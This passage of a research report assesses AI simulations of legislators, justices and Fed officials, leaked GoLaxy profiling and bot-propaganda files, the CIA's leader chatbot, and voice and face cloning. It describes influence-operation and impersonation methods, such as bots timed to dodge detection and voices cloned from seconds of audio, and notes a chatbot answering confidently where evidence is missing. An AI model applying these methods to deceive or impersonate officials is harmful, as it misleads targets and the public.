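Bills usually pass the House before they reach the Senate, which gives lobbyists time to work on senators and gives the method a set of House votes to learn from. Helm and colleagues propose a "flip score" to show which senators are most likely to break with their party. For a senator S, it is

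flip score(S) = 1 ÷ distance on the map from S to the nearest House member of the same party who crossed party lines.

A senator's flip score is 1 divided by the distance on the map to the nearest House member of the same party who broke with the party on the bill. If nobody did, the score is 0. Suppose two House Republicans broke with their party and the map places them at (1.3, 1.4) and (4, 5). A Republican senator at (1, 1) is 0.5 away from the first and 5 away from the second, and so scores 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Another Republican senator at (2.2, 2.6) is 1.5 away from the first and 3 from the second, and so scores 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. The lobbyist should call the senator with the higher score first. The scores rank senators on a single bill, and a score of 2 doesn't mean that a senator is three times as likely to switch as one who scores 0.67.

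Helm and colleagues checked the score on the four bills in their set that led to recorded Senate votes. They sorted the senators into six groups by score, and the share who crossed party lines rose steadily from group to group, with an R² above 0.8 (1 would be a perfect straight line). That figure is based on six group averages, which hide most of the differences between individual senators. They also didn't compare the score with how often each senator had broken with the party before, which is an obvious alternative. At least two of the four bills date from before 2023, so the model could also have read about the Senate votes.

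The score could be useful for a contested bill with a long gap between the two votes. The gaps for these four bills were 364, ten, five and one days. Helm and colleagues recommend that interested groups spend more of their effort on senators with high scores. Some of the team have a commercial interest in the method's success. Helm works for the company Helivan, and two other researchers work for Nomic AI, which supplied the tweets and the software that converted them into numbers.

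### Voting with the leadership

Political scientists have predicted congressional votes since the 1980s by placing legislators and bills on a common scale, usually from left to right, and assuming that members vote for the bills closest to them. Helm and colleagues cite a 2019 model, trained partly on news articles, that averaged about 90% accuracy. A language model therefore has to do more than match that accuracy to add anything new.

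*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2025) gave a language model a written profile of each of 432 members of the House. Each profile covered the member's background, party, constituency, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. For each bill, the model considered what the member thought best, what the voters wanted and what the party leaders wanted. Simulated leaders, including the Speaker and the chair of the relevant committee, voted first, and the other members learned the leaders' votes before deciding.

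With GPT-4o-mini, the system predicted about 92% of votes correctly. The best of the older trained models reached 86.5% after training on a fifth of the votes and 91.7% after training on three-fifths. The language model's advantage was that it needed far less data, which would help with newly elected members. Li and colleagues did not report how well a simple party-line rule would have done, but they tested which parts of the system mattered by removing or altering them.

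| Version of the system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 91.8% |
| No constituency details | 90.9% |
| Names and bill numbers replaced by random numbers | 90.8% |
| Names swapped between members with different views | 90.1% |
| No record of sponsored bills | 83.6% |
| No past votes | 83.4% |
| No personal information, including party | 82.9% |
| No simulated leaders | 80.7% |
| No reasoning from the three angles | 80.1% |
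| No profile at all | 78.6% |

Giving a member someone else's name lowered the score by less than two points, which suggests that the model wasn't simply remembering how each famous politician had voted. Leakage is still possible, because a bill can be recognisable without its number, and the profiles drew on Wikipedia pages from March 2024 to predict votes going back to 2021. Removing the whole profile lowered the score the most. Removing the simulated leaders lowered it by 11 points, more than removing any one part of the profile, which suggests that the system relied heavily on what the leadership wanted.

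The system also explains its predictions, but it is easy to read too much into these explanations. In Li and colleagues' example, an unnamed Republican supports a commemorative coin for the Marine Corps because of a deep respect for the military, the many veterans in the district and the party leadership's backing. These reasons are plausible, but almost any Republican could have given them.

*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' predictions of European Parliament votes with predictions based on political groups. Mistral-Large predicted 75.4% of votes correctly, against 65.3% for a rule based on how each group usually votes. But the models did worse than a baseline based on how closely the members of each group agreed with one another. Someone who can find out a group's position on a motion probably has little need for a model of each member.

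### Questions from simulated justices

Researchers have also tried for years to predict how judges will vote. *The Judge Variable* (2025) cites earlier work on the Supreme Court that used decision trees, neural networks and crowds of human forecasters. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had language models predict what a named justice would say next during oral argument. They wanted to help lawyers rehearse, particularly those who can't afford to hire former judges for a practice hearing.

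The study used 62 cases the Court heard in the first half of 2024. A model received the facts, the legal question, the transcript so far and the name of the justice who spoke next. Some versions also had a profile of the justice's legal philosophy and political leaning, and others could search the case documents and look up the justice's past votes.

Human annotators then compared pairs of responses, real or simulated, and chose the more realistic one. Counting a tie as half a win, the real justices won 41.1% of their comparisons, and the best simulator, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools, won 55.6%. Four of the eight simulators did better than the justices. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that the models had surpassed the justices. Justices often make procedural remarks or ask for a background fact, while the models asked a pointed legal question almost every time,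 and annotators may have preferred those questions because they sounded more like a judge. Some annotators had legal training, but none had argued before an appeals court.

The models were much less convincing when a lawyer misbehaved. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the lawyer's last statement so that it broke courtroom etiquette, baited the justice with political views the justice was known to oppose, or switched to arguing for the other side. A real justice would be expected to object. Even the best simulators challenged fewer than 40% of the breaches of etiquette and fewer than 10% of the other two provocations. Most just asked another legal question. An impersonator using such a model in a live exchange would risk exposure whenever the other person did something unexpected.

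Adding a justice's profile did not noticeably change the tone of the questions. This could mean that the models could already imitate the justices well without one, or that they wrote questions suited to a generic stern judge regardless of the name they were given. GPT-4o did give Chief Justice Roberts a higher share of neutral questions than Justice Alito, which fits earlier research on how the two behave in court. But none of the tests measured whether a reader could tell which justice a simulated question was meant to come from.

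The simulators were better at anticipating what the Court as a whole would ask. For 30 stretches of argument, Zhang and colleagues generated questions for each of the nine justices, three times each. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues raised in the real hearing, though the best covered only 41% of them in full. A lawyer could use such questions to prepare for the hearing without knowing which justice would raise which point. Leakage may also have improved some of the results, since the transcripts were public well before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

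### Seventeen central bankers

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time. Members leave long records of speeches, testimony and transcripts. Observers call them "hawks" if they favour higher rates to control inflation and "doves" if they are more willing to cut rates.

In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to build personas of 17 of the committee's 19 members, each with a short biography and retrieval from the member's record. Dassori works for the investment firm Wavelength Capital, and the pair run a live version of their index. Duke University's *Developing Multi-Agent Frameworks for Federal Interest Rate Prediction* (2025) describes a student project with the bank BNY that also simulated the committee's members.

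The first check was whether the personas differed from one another. All 17 answered the same 30 questions about monetary policy, and a classifier predicted which persona had written each answer. It correctly identified 48% of each persona's answers on average, about eight times the 5.9% expected from guessing. However, a persona can be distinctive without being accurate. The easiest to identify, at 93%, had the smallest record, with only 83 short statements. It may have stood out because it kept repeating the same few points.

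The second check was detectability, which Helm and Dassori define as

detectability = 1 − (the classifier's error rate ÷ the error rate of guessing).

Detectability measures how well a classifier tells generated text from real text, compared with random guessing, which is wrong half the time. For the personas, the classifier was wrong 38.5% of the time on average, which gives a detectability of 1 − 0.385 ÷ 0.5 = 0.23. Comparing real statements with other real statements gave a floor of 0.15. Personas given only a biography scored about 0.5, so retrieval made a large difference.

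Helm and Dassori used GPT-4o-mini to condense each passage of a speech or transcript into one-sentence statements of the speaker's position. The personas, which ran on the same model, then had to complete those sentences. Helm and Dassori call the generated text "nearly indistinguishable" from the real thing, but they compared it with these summaries rather than the members' own prose. The result is some evidence about whether the personas took the right positions in the right terms, but very little about whether anyone could pass off a generated speech as a governor's.

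They also ranked the members by how hawkish their personas' answers were, and compared this ranking with the members' reputations in the news. The measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if every pair of members is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The personas scored 0.63, so about four in five pairs were in the right order. But a plain average of everything each member had said, with no persona, also scored 0.63, so generating new text in the members' voices added almost nothing to what their existing text showed.

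### Predicting the next rate decision

To turn the personas into a forecast, Helm and Dassori began each question with the current inflation, unemployment and interest rates. They scored how hawkish the answers were, averaged the scores across the committee and used the result to predict whether the Fed would raise, hold or cut its rate. They limited the personas to information that was public before each meeting. This table covers the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025. The Taylor rule is a standard formula for setting interest rates from economic data.

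| Method | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last decision | 78% |
| Index, voting members only | 72% |
| Index, all members | 69% |
| Index, chair only | 69% |
| Ask each persona how it would vote | 53% |
| Taylor rule | 53% |
| Model using only the economic data | 50% |
| Always predict a hold | 47% |

The index did better than several reasonable alternatives, including a model with the same economic data, but worse than the rule that the Fed will repeat its last decision. That rule fails whenever the Fed changes course, which is when a forecast is most useful. The index correctly predicted two of the seven decisions that differed from the one before, but it never predicted a cut and so missed all six cuts. For meetings after GPT-4o-mini's training text ends in late 2023, it did no better than always predicting a hold.

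Helm and Dassori put more weight on another finding, that the index tends to move about nine months before interest rates reach the corresponding level. Central bankers often prepare the public for changes in policy, so it makes sense that their language would shift first. An investor might find that useful, but it indicates only the general direction of rates, not what the committee will do next month.

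Their work also includes a rare measurement of leakage. The Fed publishes full transcripts of its meetings after five years. When Helm and Dassori treated each transcript as if it had been available from the day of the meeting, accuracy rose from 69% to 75%, or two more correct predictions out of 32. This mistake about dates would be easy to make and hard for a reader to notice.

### Simulating the whole meeting

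*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the committee's discussion. GPT-4o plays each of the 12 voters and is given the member's biography, their recent speeches and the economic data available at the time. The simulated members discuss the economy, with junior members speaking first, and then say what rate they favour. The chair proposes a rate and the members vote. If a majority rejects the proposal, the outcome is the median of the members' preferred rates.

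The latest version, from July 2026, covers 218 meetings since February 2000. Before each meeting, Kazinnik and Sinclair reset the simulation to the actual interest rate and the Fed's actual previous statement, so errors don't build up from one meeting to the next. The table uses basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The Fed normally changes rates in steps of 25 basis points.

| Method | Average error (basis points) | Within 25 basis points | Raise, hold or cut correct | Correct when the rate changed |
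|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated meeting | 8.3 | 94.5% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| Same opinions, no discussion | 7.5 | 91.7% | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Predict no change | 12.6 | 88.1% | 66.1% | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 29.4% | 28.4% | 66.2% |

Coming within 25 basis points is weak evidence of skill, because predicting no change achieves it 88% of the time. The last column is stronger evidence, because it shows that the simulation usually got the direction right at the 74 meetings where the Fed changed its rate, which the no-change rule can never do. The discussion added nothing to the forecasts, since a mechanical voting rule applied to the same opinions did about as well. According to Kazinnik and Sinclair, discussion reduces dissent.

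Holm-Hadulla (2026), an economist at the European Central Bank, responded to an earlier version at a conference in March 2026. *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* points out that central banks decide on the rate, what to say about the future and whether to buy bonds all at once. If they decided only the rate, there would always be a median member whose preferred rate could win a majority, but there may be no such member when they decide several things. All the personas also read the same information, whereas real members have different sources, which may lead them to different beliefs.

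He also noted that accuracy was "much lower" in a second test, in which each simulated decision became the starting point for the next. In Kazinnik and Sinclair's slides for that conference, the errors in this test jump whenever the Fed changes course. A forecast for a year ahead would have the same problem, because nobody can correct it every six weeks with the Fed's actual decision.

### Did the model remember the answers?

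GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of text about past Fed decisions. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it directly for the rate change at each meeting, without giving it any economic data, it recalled 97.2% of them correctly. They give two good reasons to think the simulation doesn't rely on this memory. Nine of the simulation's ten largest errors came at meetings that the model could recall correctly, such as the emergency cut of March 2020. The simulation's average error was also about the same before and after October 2023, when the model's training text ends.

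The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the meetings after October 2023 were easier to predict. The Fed cut its rate at six of them, by 175 basis points in total, and left it unchanged at the rest. We can use those figures and the totals that Kazinnik and Sinclair report to work out how well the no-change rule would have done in each period.

| Period | Meetings | Simulation's average error | No-change rule's average error |
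|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training text ends | 196 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| After it ends | 22 | 9.1 | 8.0 |

The simulation clearly beat the no-change rule on meetings it could have read about and did slightly worse than the rule on those it couldn't. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would a period with few rate changes, because the no-change rule has no error when the Fed holds, while the simulation tends to predict odd figures such as 3.58%. Scoring only the direction of the decision avoids that problem. By that measure, the simulation got 18 of the 23 meetings from September 2023 to June 2026 right, and always predicting a hold would have got 17. The simulation may have some skill on unseen meetings, but these figures are far from enough to show it.

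Leakage can also occur when a model doesn't recall the actual interest rate. A model playing a central banker in early 2008, for example, has been trained on text about the financial crisis that followed. Kazinnik and Sinclair listed this kind of hindsight among the limitations in their March slides. Their model's accuracy on the direction of decisions rose from 77.2% in those slides to 90.8% by July, on nearly the same set of meetings. Some of the improvement may be real, but revising a model after looking at its past mistakes tends to raise its score on past decisions, whether or not it gets better at predicting future ones.

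### The person, the party and the role

A model can play a role without resembling the people who hold it, and the clearest evidence comes from an experiment on judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided. The original experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, though it should have had no legal bearing on the outcome. GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment. It behaved as judges are supposed to, so it would have been wrong about these judges in exactly the cases where they did not. The digital twins of ordinary people were likewise more rational than the people they modeled.

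Members of the Fed's rate-setting committee rarely dissent, so a model can predict the committee's decision without knowing what any one member thinks. The index was as accurate with only the chair's persona as with all of the personas. Kazinnik and Sinclair scored their simulation on the committee's rate, not on individual votes. They also set the threshold for dissent so that simulated members would dissent about as often as real ones, so a realistic dissent rate is not evidence that the personas are realistic.

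The simulation of Kevin Warsh, whom the president nominated in January 2026 to chair the Fed, suggests how fragile a model of one person can be. Warsh has long warned about inflation but had recently argued for lower rates, and the persona included both views. An earlier, simpler version of the simulation put his preferred rate at about 3.38%, with the doves. The current version puts it at 3.64%, in the middle of the committee, so a change in the software moved his simulated position from a cut to a hold.

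Kazinnik and Sinclair also used the simulation to study events that haven't happened. When a president secretly pressed the simulated chair for a cut of 100 basis points, the other members outvoted the chair and the rate hardly moved. When the president made the demand publicly, the committee moved about 10 basis points towards it, and it moved about as far when the president publicly demanded a rise. Kazinnik and Sinclair suggest that members converge on a number once it is public. But language models can also drift towards a number simply because it is in the prompt, and no real vote exists to test which explanation is right. Someone planning a pressure campaign could run the same experiment, but would have no more reason to trust the result.

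### Forecasts made before the event

The studies of Congress and the Supreme Court all used votes and hearings that had already taken place. Only the Fed simulation has results from forecasts recorded in advance, and there are very few of those forecasts.

The first case is only partly a forecast. George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* (2026) reports that Sinclair ran the simulation hours before the July 2025 meeting, and that both the simulated and the real committee kept the rate unchanged. The article also credits the simulation with anticipating dissent, since two governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, voted for a cut. But in Kazinnik and Sinclair's October 2025 draft, nobody dissented in the basic simulation. The simulated Waller began to dissent only after they added political pressure and assumed that he would favour lower rates to improve his chances of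 becoming chair. They gave Bowman a much smaller push of the same kind, and the dissenter was almost always Waller. The assumption about Waller may have been shrewd, but the researchers supplied it. They published the first version of the paper in September, after the real votes were known.

On 10 April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded predictions for the next two Fed meetings. Their simulation predicted a cut in April and a rise in June, but the Fed held its rate both times. They later corrected the prompts and reran both meetings, and the simulation produced two holds. They report the original failures and describe the corrected results as retrospective. Sinclair describes the system as a simulator rather than a forecaster.

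Since July 2026 they have committed to a stricter procedure. Five to seven days before each meeting, they store a forecast and the prediction-market odds in a public repository, so that nobody can change the forecast afterwards. The first forecast, for the 28–29 July meeting, was a rate of 3.58%, which counts as a hold. The procedure covers only four meetings by the end of 2026. The Fed has held its rate at about two-thirds of its meetings since 2000, so even someone who always predicts a hold would have roughly a one in five chance of getting all four right.

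## Who is already using AI to profile officials?

Unlike academic researchers, governments and companies that profile officials rarely publish their methods and scores, so outsiders depend on leaks, interviews and sales material. The fullest evidence concerns GoLaxy, a Beijing data company whose internal files leaked in 2025, and a chatbot that the CIA built to play foreign leaders. In both cases we know far more about what people built than about whether it worked.

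### How the GoLaxy files came out

The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that in April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein a link to a collection of PDFs in Chinese, with technical diagrams and photographs of prominent Americans. Goldstein, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service now at Vanderbilt University, stayed up pasting chunks of them into a language model to find out what they were. He then brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and was at first very sceptical.

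The colleague was a security researcher, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push*. In August, The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the original leaker appeared to be an employee angry about pay and working conditions. Vanderbilt later put all 399 pages online. Goldstein and Benson, in *The GoLaxy Documents*, present the release as a way for journalists and policymakers to examine the evidence directly.

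The GoLaxy files are probably genuine. When reporters contacted the company, references to its national security work began to disappear from its website. Former American officials told The New York Times that US spy agencies had information confirming the company's work with Chinese intelligence. The files also contain many mundane details that a forger would be unlikely to invent, such as a 2020 sales plan with targets for three salespeople GoLaxy had not yet hired.

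The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, founded GoLaxy. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) puts the company's 2022 valuation at only $44.2 million.

### Files on politicians

The most detailed files concern Taiwan. In the archive, Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, found 170 files on Taiwanese politicians, including President William Lai. According to Taipei Times (2026), the files cover party, jobs, birthplace, residence, education and religion, and include a short biography. A linked database records each party's attitude to China. A user could ask it which politicians in the "pan-green" camp (the parties cooler towards Beijing) were organising anti-China campaigns in a given place. The company also held about 23 million household registration records from closed sources, roughly one for every person in Taiwan.

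Another project aimed to sort people who appeared in at least 50,000 news articles into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 in each group. These categories are crude, but they might be more useful to an influence campaign than a personality score because, like the "flip score" for American senators, they are meant to show who might change position.

In the United States, most of the attention went to a claim about 117 members of Congress, but reports differ on what the number means. The New York Times reported that GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members. All those listed in the documents were Republicans, though the Times said GoLaxy had probably collected data on Democrats too. The Record reported "at least 117 Republican members", and Defense One reported at least 117 sitting lawmakers without giving their party. The Online Citizen's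 *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which follows Doublethink Lab's reading, describes a dashboard covering all members of the 117th Congress.

The 117th Congress sat from January 2021 to January 2023 and had 535 voting members. The three representatives the Times names (Byron Donalds, Chip Roy and Andy Biggs) all served in it. Someone may therefore have confused the number of a Congress with a count of people. The released archive doesn't show whether this happened, because most of it is page images and the searchable text contains no list of members. Either way, GoLaxy claimed to hold data on many members of Congress, and the names made public are Republican.

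The other American totals also vary. The New York Times reports more than 2,000 political and public figures, plus 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The Online Citizen reports more than 4,000 political figures and 5,000 journalists. They may be describing different pages. These counts reveal little about how much the company knew about each person, and the Times found nothing in the documents to show how detailed the American data were or what GoLaxy did with them.

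### What a profile contained

The best picture of a GoLaxy profile comes from a March 2024 requirements document, in which GoLaxy specified an intelligence monitoring system. An analyst would build a page about a person by dragging in components from a ready-made set of 19. Some cover the person's education, career, family tree and social media accounts. Others use software that reads the person's public statements, counts them by day, labels their tone and picks out topics and most-used words. One chart shows the days and hours when the person is usually online. Much of the basic biography was to come from Wikidata, a free public database.

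The same document has a template for American elections. Clicking a candidate's picture opens their personal profile. Campaign promises related to China appear in red, and another table is supposed to record whether past winners kept their promises.

None of the 19 components scores the person's character, forecasts a decision or writes in the person's voice. The election forecasts were to come from polls and betting sites. In this report's terms, the system is a well-organised file, not a digital twin. Parts of it were unfinished. The section on relationship analysis says only that the requirements are undecided and that users want as few steps as possible.

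Other papers in the archive describe more ambitious work. In a pitch to leaders of the Academy, the company claims that it can describe a target's habits, political leanings and opinions, and that it has a first version of "psychological" profiling for groups. The pitch includes no test results. Another project aimed to infer the sex, age, occupation, location and education of 200,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong, much as language models have since done with Reddit comments. By the time of the progress report, the team had found about 170,000 accounts that probably belonged to Hong Kong users.

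GoLaxy's staff knew some of the weaknesses. In a planning presentation, they complained that the team's intelligence reports lacked special data, depth and inside information. A profile of a minister needs these to be more useful than an encyclopedia entry.

### From files to messages

GoLaxy calls its propaganda system GoPro. It gathers posts about a political event, identifies the influential people, helps a writer draft a response and distributes it through fake accounts. GoLaxy's pitch uses Hong Kong's 2020 national security law as an example. The system picked out about 3,000 main participants and more than 100 opinion leaders from 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users. The drafting tools could continue a text or reword one article into several versions. The team said it had built up "hundreds" of human-like bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram.

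The Record describes personas handcrafted for a single target, and Goldstein says in the same article that they are "in theory, tailored to the individual". The older engineering documents point to a less refined method. A rule sheet from November 2020 allows bulk posting, with many bots posting the same message at once, but to avoid detection it forbids any one bot to repeat the message within four hours.

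A later GoLaxy project was closer to personalisation. It was meant to simulate the tastes and speech of target audiences and produce at least 100 virtual characters able to chat in Mandarin, Hoklo and English. Taipei Times says the company created these characters, while The Online Citizen says it planned to, and much of the alarm about GoLaxy depends on which account is right.

The targets in the documents are mostly the general public and the people who influence it. The searchable text has no example of a message written to change one official's mind. One document discusses misleading enemy leaders by feeding them precisely aimed information, but it attributes the idea to RAND, an American research organisation, and uses it to argue that China is falling behind.

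Most of the dated files come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so much of the archive describes software older than today's language models. The New York Times reports that GoLaxy uses the Chinese model DeepSeek, but its source for this is the company's website, not the leak. The company's current tools could be much better than the ones in the files.

### What was used, and did it work?

| Item | Evidence that it existed | Evidence of use | Measured effect |
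|---|---|---|---|
| Files on Taiwanese politicians | Strong: the leak shows their contents | The company names government and military clients, but no particular use | None |
| Files on members of Congress | The company's claim, with some names and photographs | None | None |
| Hong Kong targeting | The company's own account | The company's own account | None |
| Bot accounts | The company claims hundreds; Doublethink Lab traced four | Some posting, at an early stage | None |
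| Advice on Taiwan's 2024 election | Strong: a dated report | The report recommends action, but doesn't show that anyone took it | None |

The four accounts are among the few pieces of evidence from outside the company. Doublethink Lab is confident about them because GoLaxy engineers, whose names and photographs appear elsewhere in the files, had followed or befriended two of the accounts.

The pitch is harder to judge, because GoLaxy was asking for money and had reason to exaggerate. In one version, it says that the Ministry of State Security, the government office for Hong Kong affairs and several military units already use parts of GoPro. In another, it admits that the project has no state funding yet and is only the first step in a long effort. The team's plan for 2021 leaves finding GoPro's core users until 2022 and 2023. From these documents, the team looks like a research group with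 some official trials and few settled customers, though that may have changed since.

The company did claim that GoPro had "produced certain political effects" in Chinese government departments, but this described how its clients had received the work, not whether it had changed anyone's mind in Hong Kong.

For Taiwan, the archive has a weekly report on online opinion, finished on 1 December 2023, six weeks before the presidential election. It covers 634,448 posts and reactions and ends with advice, including a suggestion to mobilise online commentators against the ruling party's charge that the main opposition was selling out the island. The report forecast a two-way race between those two parties. It put support for the third candidate, Ko Wen-je, below 20% and said he would probably be pushed to the margins. The two larger parties did finish first and second, but Ko won about 26% of the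 vote.

Nobody has shown that GoLaxy affected the election result. The ruling party kept the presidency but in a weaker position, and former officials and experts interviewed by The New York Times disagreed about the campaign. During the pandemic, the company had used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy. This apparently had little effect, since public opposition eventually forced the government to abandon the policy. American officials saw no sign of a GoLaxy operation in the United States. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told the news site Nextgov/FCW that AI can certainly augment influence operations, but that it remains unclear whether it increases their impact.

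GoLaxy denies nearly all of this. It told The New York Times that it had built no bot network or psychological profiling tool, had done no work on Hong Kong or other elections, and had no affiliation with any government body. It said its products relied mainly on open data, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". The claim about open data is partly fair, since the personal profiles draw heavily on Wikidata and public posts. The rest is hard to believe, because the election report carries the company's name on its last page and the household records did not come from an open source.

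### Other Chinese firms

GoLaxy is one of many companies in its market. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) traces the industry to the Communist Party's fear of online anger at home. In 2016 a central directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to outbursts of this kind, and since then courts, hospitals and tax offices have bought monitoring services from dozens of vendors. A smaller group of firms sells to the military and the security services. One of them, Beijing TRS, sells to the Ministry of State Security and specialises in predicting election results.

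Ohlberg is cautious about how well any of this works abroad. GoLaxy had trouble creating fake people on Facebook and was short of money. Most of the industry's commenting systems still need human operators, and fully autonomous ones seem to be largely in testing. But language models remove one old bottleneck, the shortage of staff who write good English or German. Other companies could also supply GoLaxy's customers if it closed.

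A second leak, from Geedge Networks, concerns ordinary citizens. Geedge sells a commercial version of China's internet filtering system. Its researchers explored using language models to combine people's locations, browsing and contacts into profiles of "harmful" individuals, in order to anticipate what they would do next and with whom. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) says the accuracy of such systems is unclear and may fall short of what their designers hope. In 2024 a shortage of advanced chips pushed Geedge towards simpler methods.

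The case still matters for officials because Geedge has exported its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Equipment that monitors a country's internet traffic can also monitor its ministers and their secretaries. The Geedge files contain no evidence that China has accessed the data these systems collect abroad, or that anyone has used the systems to model an official.

### The CIA's virtual leaders

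There is better evidence for the CIA's chatbot than for anything at GoLaxy, because the agency talked about it openly. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) reports that the agency had spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts question virtual presidents and prime ministers. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said the agency had put the app into production cheaply and quickly.

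The chatbot is meant to help analysts write profiles of leaders and anticipate what they will do. Those profiles draw on public information and on intelligence from spies. The agency has not made clear whether the chatbot is also given the secret material. That access would matter a lot, because secret recordings could include the kind of private speech that researchers lacked when they studied Putin.

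The CIA has published no accuracy figures, though it is unusually well placed to produce them. Before a summit, it could ask the chatbot what a leader will raise, then compare the answer with its own reports of the meeting. It may already do this in secret. Mulchandani praised the project's speed and cost, which isn't evidence that the virtual leaders resemble the real ones. An analyst can write "we don't know" in a profile, but a chatbot playing a president is more likely to give an answer anyway, which could hide gaps in the evidence from the people relying on it.

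### Universities and data sellers

Much of the biographical work can be done without espionage. In February 2026, a Peking University laboratory announced a database of about 16,000 members of the American political elite since 1776. PKU Analytics Lab for Global Risk Politics' *美国核心政治精英全履历数据库 (US-PED)* (2026) describes how language-model agents gathered each person's offices, education, relatives and party changes, and people checked the results. Yang's related *US Congressional Legislators Database* covers 8,841 members of Congress. Both are academic projects, and political scientists in many countries produce similar ones, but they also contain several of the kinds of information listed in GoLaxy's template.

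Records of what legislators do are for sale. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislative Datasets* offers weekly snapshots of every bill and vote and, on request, a 350-gigabyte body of text for training models. A buyer would still have to build and test a model.

Some people with money at stake have begun using AI to profile officials, including the researchers who built the live Federal Reserve index and the digital twins of Congress. If private clients already use better models, they have good reason to keep quiet, because a forecast of a rate decision loses its value once everyone in the market has it.

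### Rehearsing a negotiation

Diplomats could make legitimate use of these tools to prepare for negotiations. In the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy*, Gerald McMahon imagined officials practising against an avatar of their counterpart, based on the person's statements, videos and writings, and perhaps also their emails and phone calls. A negotiator could try out an offer and see what objections the avatar raised. Even an imperfect avatar might be useful, since the simulated Supreme Court justices raised many of the issues that came up in the real hearings.

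The CIA had already been working on its chatbot for more than a year when McMahon wrote in May 2024 that the technology might be far off.

A profile of an official is as useful to a manipulator as to a negotiator. Suppose it shows that a minister distrusts foreign investors because a mine in her district closed after a takeover. An ambassador could use this to open a meeting with guarantees about jobs, while a propagandist could make sure she sees an invented story about another closure. Because both need the same facts about her, a company that supplies the model would see much the same questions from each.

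One of the GoLaxy files is a request form, apparently filled in for a client with Chinese-funded projects abroad, for monitoring senior politicians, generals, party leaders and tribal chiefs in 14 named countries, including Pakistan and Angola. Such demand can look ordinary, since a Western mining company might order something similar from a risk consultancy.

These cases differ more clearly in where the data came from and how the finished profile is used. Using household records from a closed database is different in kind from using speeches. Negotiators who rehearse against a minister's avatar then meet the minister under their own names, so the minister knows who is doing the persuading and why, whereas GoLaxy designed its bots to hide this from people.

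Rehearsal could still do some harm. McMahon worries that leaders who think their rivals can predict them will try to become unpredictable. They might restrict what the public can learn about them, plant misleading statements, or accept a loss in a trade deal to make the other side's model less accurate. Leaders might do this if they believe the models are accurate, even though the published results suggest the models may not work. Those who distorted the public record would also mislead voters.

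## How convincing are AI imitations of a person's writing, voice and face?

An impersonator has to persuade the target that a letter, phone call or video comes from someone who had nothing to do with it. The evidence of success is strongest for voices. Strangers usually accept a voice clone, synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, as that person's real voice. Software can still measure differences between most imitated writing and the real thing, though readers may not notice them. We know much less about how convincing imitations are on live video calls, or to targets who know the impersonated person well, as a minister's private secretary would.

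### How software copies writing, a voice and a face

A language model can imitate someone's writing from samples in its prompt or after fine-tuning on the person's work. Either way, it picks up patterns such as sentence length and punctuation without anyone having to list them.

Voice cloning separates how someone sounds from what they say. One program converts a recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice. A second program, a speech synthesiser trained on many speakers, uses those numbers to turn text into speech in that voice. In a related method, voice conversion, someone speaks into a microphone and the software changes the voice but keeps the words.

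Because software represents a voice as a list of numbers, it can also blend two voices. An equal blend of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4) would be (0.4, 0.6), though real systems use far longer lists. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked listeners to compare blends of two cloned voices with a real recording of one of the speakers. When that speaker contributed no more than a tenth of the blend, listeners judged the blend and the recording to be the same person 24% of the time. This rose to 37% for roughly equal blends and 50% when the speaker contributed more than nine-tenths.

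Live face replacement needs a performer in front of a camera. In each frame, the software estimates the performer's expression and head angle, then draws the impersonated person's face over the performer's with the same expression and angle. Other systems animate a face from sound alone. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) lists systems of both kinds that run in real time. *Personhood credentials* (2024) had already described callers using AI to take on another person's appearance over video chat.

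These imitations don't need much source material. The American Institute of Physics reports that 10 seconds of speech can be enough to clone a voice. Tang and Groh made each of their clones from a single interview or podcast clip, and the recordings in their study averaged about 12 seconds. Some face systems need no separate training on the person they show. Imitating someone's writing takes more material, from a couple of thousand words in a prompt to an author's complete works for fine-tuning.

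A minister supplies all of this in an ordinary week. Parliaments broadcast their debates and central banks film their press conferences, usually with good microphones, good lighting and the speaker facing the camera. Officials can't avoid being recorded, because speaking in public is part of their job. Their staff appear in public much less, so a fraudster would usually find it easier to impersonate a minister to her secretary than to impersonate the secretary to the minister.

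### Can strangers recognise a cloned voice?

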